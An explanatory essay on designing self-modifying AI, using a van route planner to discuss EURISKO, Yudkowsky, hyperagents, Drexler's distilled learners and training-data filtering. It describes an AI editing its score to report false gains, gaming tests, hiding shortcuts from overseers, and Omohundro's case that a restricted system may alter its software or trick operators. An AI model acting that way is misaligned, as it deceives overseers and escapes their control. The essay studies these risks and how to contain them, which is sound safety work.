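Nobody knows yet whether better records would improve the models' judgement of research, but anyone who builds a self-modifying system has to decide what to give it and what to let it change. People who think knowledge matters most would decide differently from those who favour reasoning.

Suppose a delivery company has a program that plans routes for its vans. The program starts with a rough route, swaps pairs of stops, keeps any swap that shortens the route, and finishes when no swap helps. It often gets stuck on a mediocre route because reaching a better one would require temporarily accepting a longer one. The company lets the program rewrite this search procedure.

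### How the program represents itself

Lenat's experience with EURISKO's slots suggests dividing the search procedure into small labelled parts. The route planner might have four, which propose changes to a route, put them in order, decide whether to accept each one, and decide when to stop. Each part would have a record of its purpose, inputs and outputs. The acceptance part, for instance, takes two route lengths and returns yes or no, so the planner needs very little understanding to edit it sensibly. With five versions of each part, the planner could assemble 5⁴, or 625, search procedures from 20 short pieces of code, and nearly all of them would run.

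But the labels also limit what the planner can find. It might do better to build each route one stop at a time instead of starting from a rough route. That would take new versions of all four parts at once, because any one new part would fail alongside the three old ones. Yudkowsky describes a similar problem in evolution. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter codons, and the 64 codons encode only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. By his account, evolution can't reassign a spare codon to a new amino acid in a complex organism, because this would wreck nearly everything else unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Human programmers routinely plan coordinated changes. So on Yudkowsky's view, the planner should understand how its parts work together, so that it can change how the work is divided among them.

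Language models have made it less necessary to label code. Zhang and colleagues gave their first hyperagent little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. Its descendants edited ordinary Python and added some labelled structure of their own, such as reusable prompt templates.

Weights are much harder to edit than code. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) review attempts to remove capabilities from trained models and conclude that this is extremely hard, partly because models aren't organised in a way that makes removal easy. If the planner's search procedure were stored in a model's weights, the planner could retrain the model but couldn't directly correct the acceptance rule. A builder should therefore use labelled code for whatever the program is supposed to edit, and let the program change the labels once it can coordinate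 several edits.

### What to supply in advance

Lenat would have supplied a large stock of facts. Facts about streets and traffic would help the planner choose routes, but they don't explain why its search gets stuck. Yudkowsky would have put most of the work into general intelligence. In a mailing-list message from February 2002, he guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go there, 10% into making it self-improving, and 10% into making it "Friendly", his term for AI that benefits people. Building general intelligence would be far too much work for a route planner, but his estimate shows how little extra work he thought self-improvement would need.

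Expertise in programming and search is now easy to supply. Any good language model can describe simulated annealing, which addresses the planner's problem by sometimes accepting a worse route.

A self-model can also take little work to build, since a log of the planner's own searches would be a useful start. If testing one search procedure takes ten minutes, testing all 625 combinations would take more than four days. But if the log shows that the search nearly always stalls when the acceptance part has rejected every remaining change, the planner can test just the five acceptance rules, in 50 minutes. The planner needs some reasoning to draw that conclusion, but it couldn't get the information in the log by reasoning about streets.

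The builder may not have to write the self-model. Zhang and colleagues' first hyperagent received only the number of rounds remaining and the locations of its code and earlier results. In one case, a hyperagent predicted that 99% of research papers would be accepted and was right 49% of the time. It had added a check for lopsided predictions, and after it corrected the fault, accuracy rose to 63%. A hyperagent also wrote code that recommended fundamental changes when more than five rounds remained and cautious fixes near the end. The examples are hand-picked, and Zhang and colleagues don't measure how much each one helped. Still, the examples suggest that a system with good programming skills can build part of its self-model if it can read its past results.

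### How to judge a change

As with the Gödel machine, proof works well for changes that only save time, such as storing distances that the planner currently recalculates. The planner needs to know only its own code and hardware to prove that such a change will help. To prove that accepting worse routes will help, it would also need axioms about future deliveries.

Testing lets the planner use past cases instead of those axioms. The company could run the old and new procedures on its records of earlier days. Suppose the new procedure shortens routes by 2% on average, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Over 100 days the standard error is 10/√100, or 1 point, so the company can barely distinguish the gain from chance. But if the planner tries 50 useless changes on those same days, the best will typically look about 2.2% better. The company therefore needs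 to check the best change on days that weren't used to choose it. Zhang and colleagues similarly hid their final test tasks from the hyperagents, though they point out that a system can still game the scores it has access to.

Tests have another weakness, which Yudkowsky identified in evolution. They select changes that worked in past cases, without accounting for how later cases may differ. If the company is about to buy electric vans, a procedure could do very well on the old records but leave no time for charging. A planner could anticipate this only by using its own judgement, which would require knowledge of the business as well as reasoning.

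The developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that a version's own test score is also a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports their proof that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of each version's descendants could simulate a Gödel machine, but real systems can only estimate that value.

Because the route planner's tests take only ten minutes, it can use its judgement to choose which changes to test and the test results to decide which ones to keep.

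A program can drift from its purpose even when each change is carefully tested. Suppose the company's score counts distance but not lateness, and each change that passes makes late deliveries 3% more common. After 20 changes, late deliveries have risen by 81%. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a more serious version. An AI built by people with shallow insight makes haphazard changes that improve it overall but may alter its values. Once it is clever enough to guarantee its further improvements, its values stop changing. Introducing proof late would make this worse, because it would preserve whatever values the AI had by then.

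### What the program may not edit

EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic is a good reason to prevent the planner from changing its score, test records and log. If it could edit the score, the easiest way to improve it would be to report routes as shorter than they are. The company should also protect the limits on computing time and a copy of the last working version.

It is harder to decide how deeply the planner should be able to edit itself. In an exchange with Yudkowsky in 2002, Goertzel compared a brain that learns new ways of learning with one that could add new neurotransmitters and one that could rebuild itself at the molecular level. The planner might similarly choose between search methods, rewrite a method, or rewrite the language its methods are written in. Deeper access allows more improvements but makes protection harder, because a planner that can rewrite its programming language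 can get round any ban that relies on that language.

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment very close to the route planner example. Their system normally uses a fixed rule to choose which earlier hyperagents to develop further. The rule starts by giving each one a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint)))

The midpoint is the average of the three best scores so far. A hyperagent at the midpoint gets a weight of 0.5, and one that scores 0.1 lower gets 0.27. The rule then favours hyperagents with few working offspring.

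In the experiment, the system started with a random selection rule that it could rewrite. It reached an average score of 0.491 on paper review and robot rewards, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random. But the 95% interval for the 0.491 score runs from 0.387 to 0.512, so the gain is uncertain, and the system didn't outperform the human-written rule. Keeping the search rule fixed therefore sacrificed little performance in this case. Zhang and colleagues say that fixing selection and evaluation makes the system safer and more stable, though it limits how far the system can modify itself.

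Other systems have fewer restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which replaces pieces of its own code while it runs and is designed to search the whole space of possible agent designs.

Omohundro (2008) argued that outside restrictions eventually lead to an arms race. If the benefit is large enough, a system that can't modify its own machine code has a reason to alter the software it runs in, or to trick a human operator into making the change. This assumes a system that plans and understands its surroundings, which the route planner doesn't do. But the objection gets stronger as the system improves itself, so a protected file that is enough at the start may later stop working.

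Waser, in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, proposes putting the restriction in the system's motives, as moral emotions that it can't modify any more than people can modify theirs. This would also protect the designers' mistakes. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described an AI that would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what acting well meant. Such an AI would have to be able to revise its values, and he presented it as an ideal rather than a finished design.

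### Self-improvement without reasoning

In 2002, Yudkowsky conceded that self-improvement might begin without general intelligence. This worried him because he couldn't think of a way to place a system that doesn't reason deliberately "within the human moral frame of reference".

He doesn't develop the argument, but the route planner example suggests one. If the score counts only distance, a blind process of variation and testing will favour versions that skip remote customers. A planner that could reason about the company's purpose might recognise that the company doesn't want customers skipped. People can't explain this to a blind process, so they can only notice what has gone wrong and change the score.

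However, a system can understand what people want without acting on it. A planner that understood the company's wishes could use that understanding to find shortcuts the company wouldn't notice, whereas a blind search can't plan to hide anything. People already use many unreasoning optimisers, such as compilers, by restricting what they can change and checking the results. For a planner with four editable parts, blind search and a good test may well be the safer choice. Yudkowsky's worry is much more convincing for an unreasoning process that keeps improving until people can no longer check what it produces.

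### Systems that only answer questions

Hanson suggested restricting what a system can do. In his 2008 Overcoming Bias post defending Cyc, he wrote that a system like Cyc would be hard to see as very dangerous if it only drew conclusions and asked questions, even if it knew an awful lot. A route planner restricted this way would propose a new search procedure, and an engineer would decide whether to install it. Extra knowledge would improve its proposals without giving it any new way to act.

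But people act on answers. If the planner proposes 200 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the engineer would need 33 hours a day to review them all and will soon start approving changes unread. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could change far faster than people can audit them. Omohundro's point about tricking an operator also applies to a system that can only talk. A system without aims of its own can still do harm if someone asks it how to make a weapon. Hanson's remark seems right about Cyc, but it is less reassuring about a system whose answers include new versions of itself.

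### Drexler's distilled learners

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed restricting knowledge. MDL stands for minimum description length, which is roughly the size of the shortest description of a system. He assumes that people have AI systems that can already improve other AI systems, but can't understand how they work inside. People could then ask such a system for a smaller AI instead of a smarter one:

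Improve(AI, AI, smallest version that still passes the tests) → distilled AI

The tests check whether the new system can learn a wide range of subjects after suitable teaching, and whether it can still improve AI systems. It doesn't have to know those subjects beforehand. Suppose a vocabulary of 100,000 words takes 50 bits a word, or five million bits. A system that can learn the words from a teacher doesn't need to store them, so the smallest version leaves them out, along with history, most of biology, and specific plans for acting in the outside world. The system can't deduce the missing vocabulary, since logic doesn't determine whether its users speak English or Chinese.

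People would then teach each copy of the distilled learner one speciality, using only knowledge they had checked. They could compress each specialist again so that it stopped learning, and restart it from the same saved state for every task so that it carried nothing over from earlier ones. Several specialists could work together on larger jobs. In Drexler's engineering example, one discusses the requirements with the user while others generate designs and test them in simulation.

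A distilled route planner would keep general methods for searching networks but lose its street map. If the company gave it a new map with numbered junctions and no place names, it could plan good routes without any information about vans.

The strongest objection is that a powerful learner may infer much more than its teachers intended. Even with numbered junctions, the delivery records would show when people are at home and which days they take off. Drexler admits that the reach of such inferences can be "extraordinarily hard to judge". Better learners can infer more, so this restriction is least reliable for the systems that need it most. He also accepts that safe specialists could combine into a risky system.

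Another limitation of the plan is that distillation could leave a system ignorant of the world but still very good at self-improvement. Drexler expects a distilled learner to keep, at least implicitly, some knowledge from formal sciences such as mathematics, logic and computer science, which is the very knowledge it would use to redesign itself. He intends this result, and relies on people to do the distilling before any system becomes a dangerous agent, or to go back to a saved version from before that point.

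### Leaving knowledge out of language models

More recent work leaves dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes how to remove documents related to biological threats by flagging those that contain suspicious terms, then checking them with a small classifier. This filtering takes less than 1% as much computing as the training. Rathi and Radford report that a filtered model with 6.9 billion weights was ten times as resistant to hostile retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training.

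Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". They got slightly worse at biology, but not noticeably worse at other subjects.

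They also measured how much medical text was needed to restore the missing ability. The model trained with token filtering needed 13 times as much as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading unlearning procedure.

This is good evidence that limiting what a model knows can limit what it can do, at least for small models answering from memory. Medicine is a favourable case, though, because much of it consists of facts that nobody could derive by reasoning. A capable model might learn a lot from the little that gets through a filter. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. They warn that their filter removes text about a subject but may leave other text that contributes to an ability. Larger models might also recover the ability from a few examples found with a search tool,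 and document filtering has already proved weak when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

That last weakness matters a great deal for self-modification, because a program that edits itself has to read its own code. If the company removed every text about search methods from the route planner's training data, the planner wouldn't know about simulated annealing, but it could still read its acceptance rule, see that the rule rejects every longer route, and try relaxing it.

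In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected safety measures that depend on an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He thought they might work very well for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term". Missing knowledge is a different kind of limit, but a system that can learn may be able to remove it too. Rathi and Radford recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. They argue that even if an advanced model could work out the missing knowledge, it would have to reason at length to do so, which would give monitoring software more to detect. This helps only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

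*DETER* (2026) tests whether developers can make relearning harder by using the data that a filter would throw away. At intervals during training, extra updates suppress the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers measure how much retraining an attacker would need to recover it. A self-improving system that controlled its own training would be in much the same position as that attacker. If it needed 13 times as much retraining, its relearning would be delayed for a time that depended on how much text and computing power it could get.
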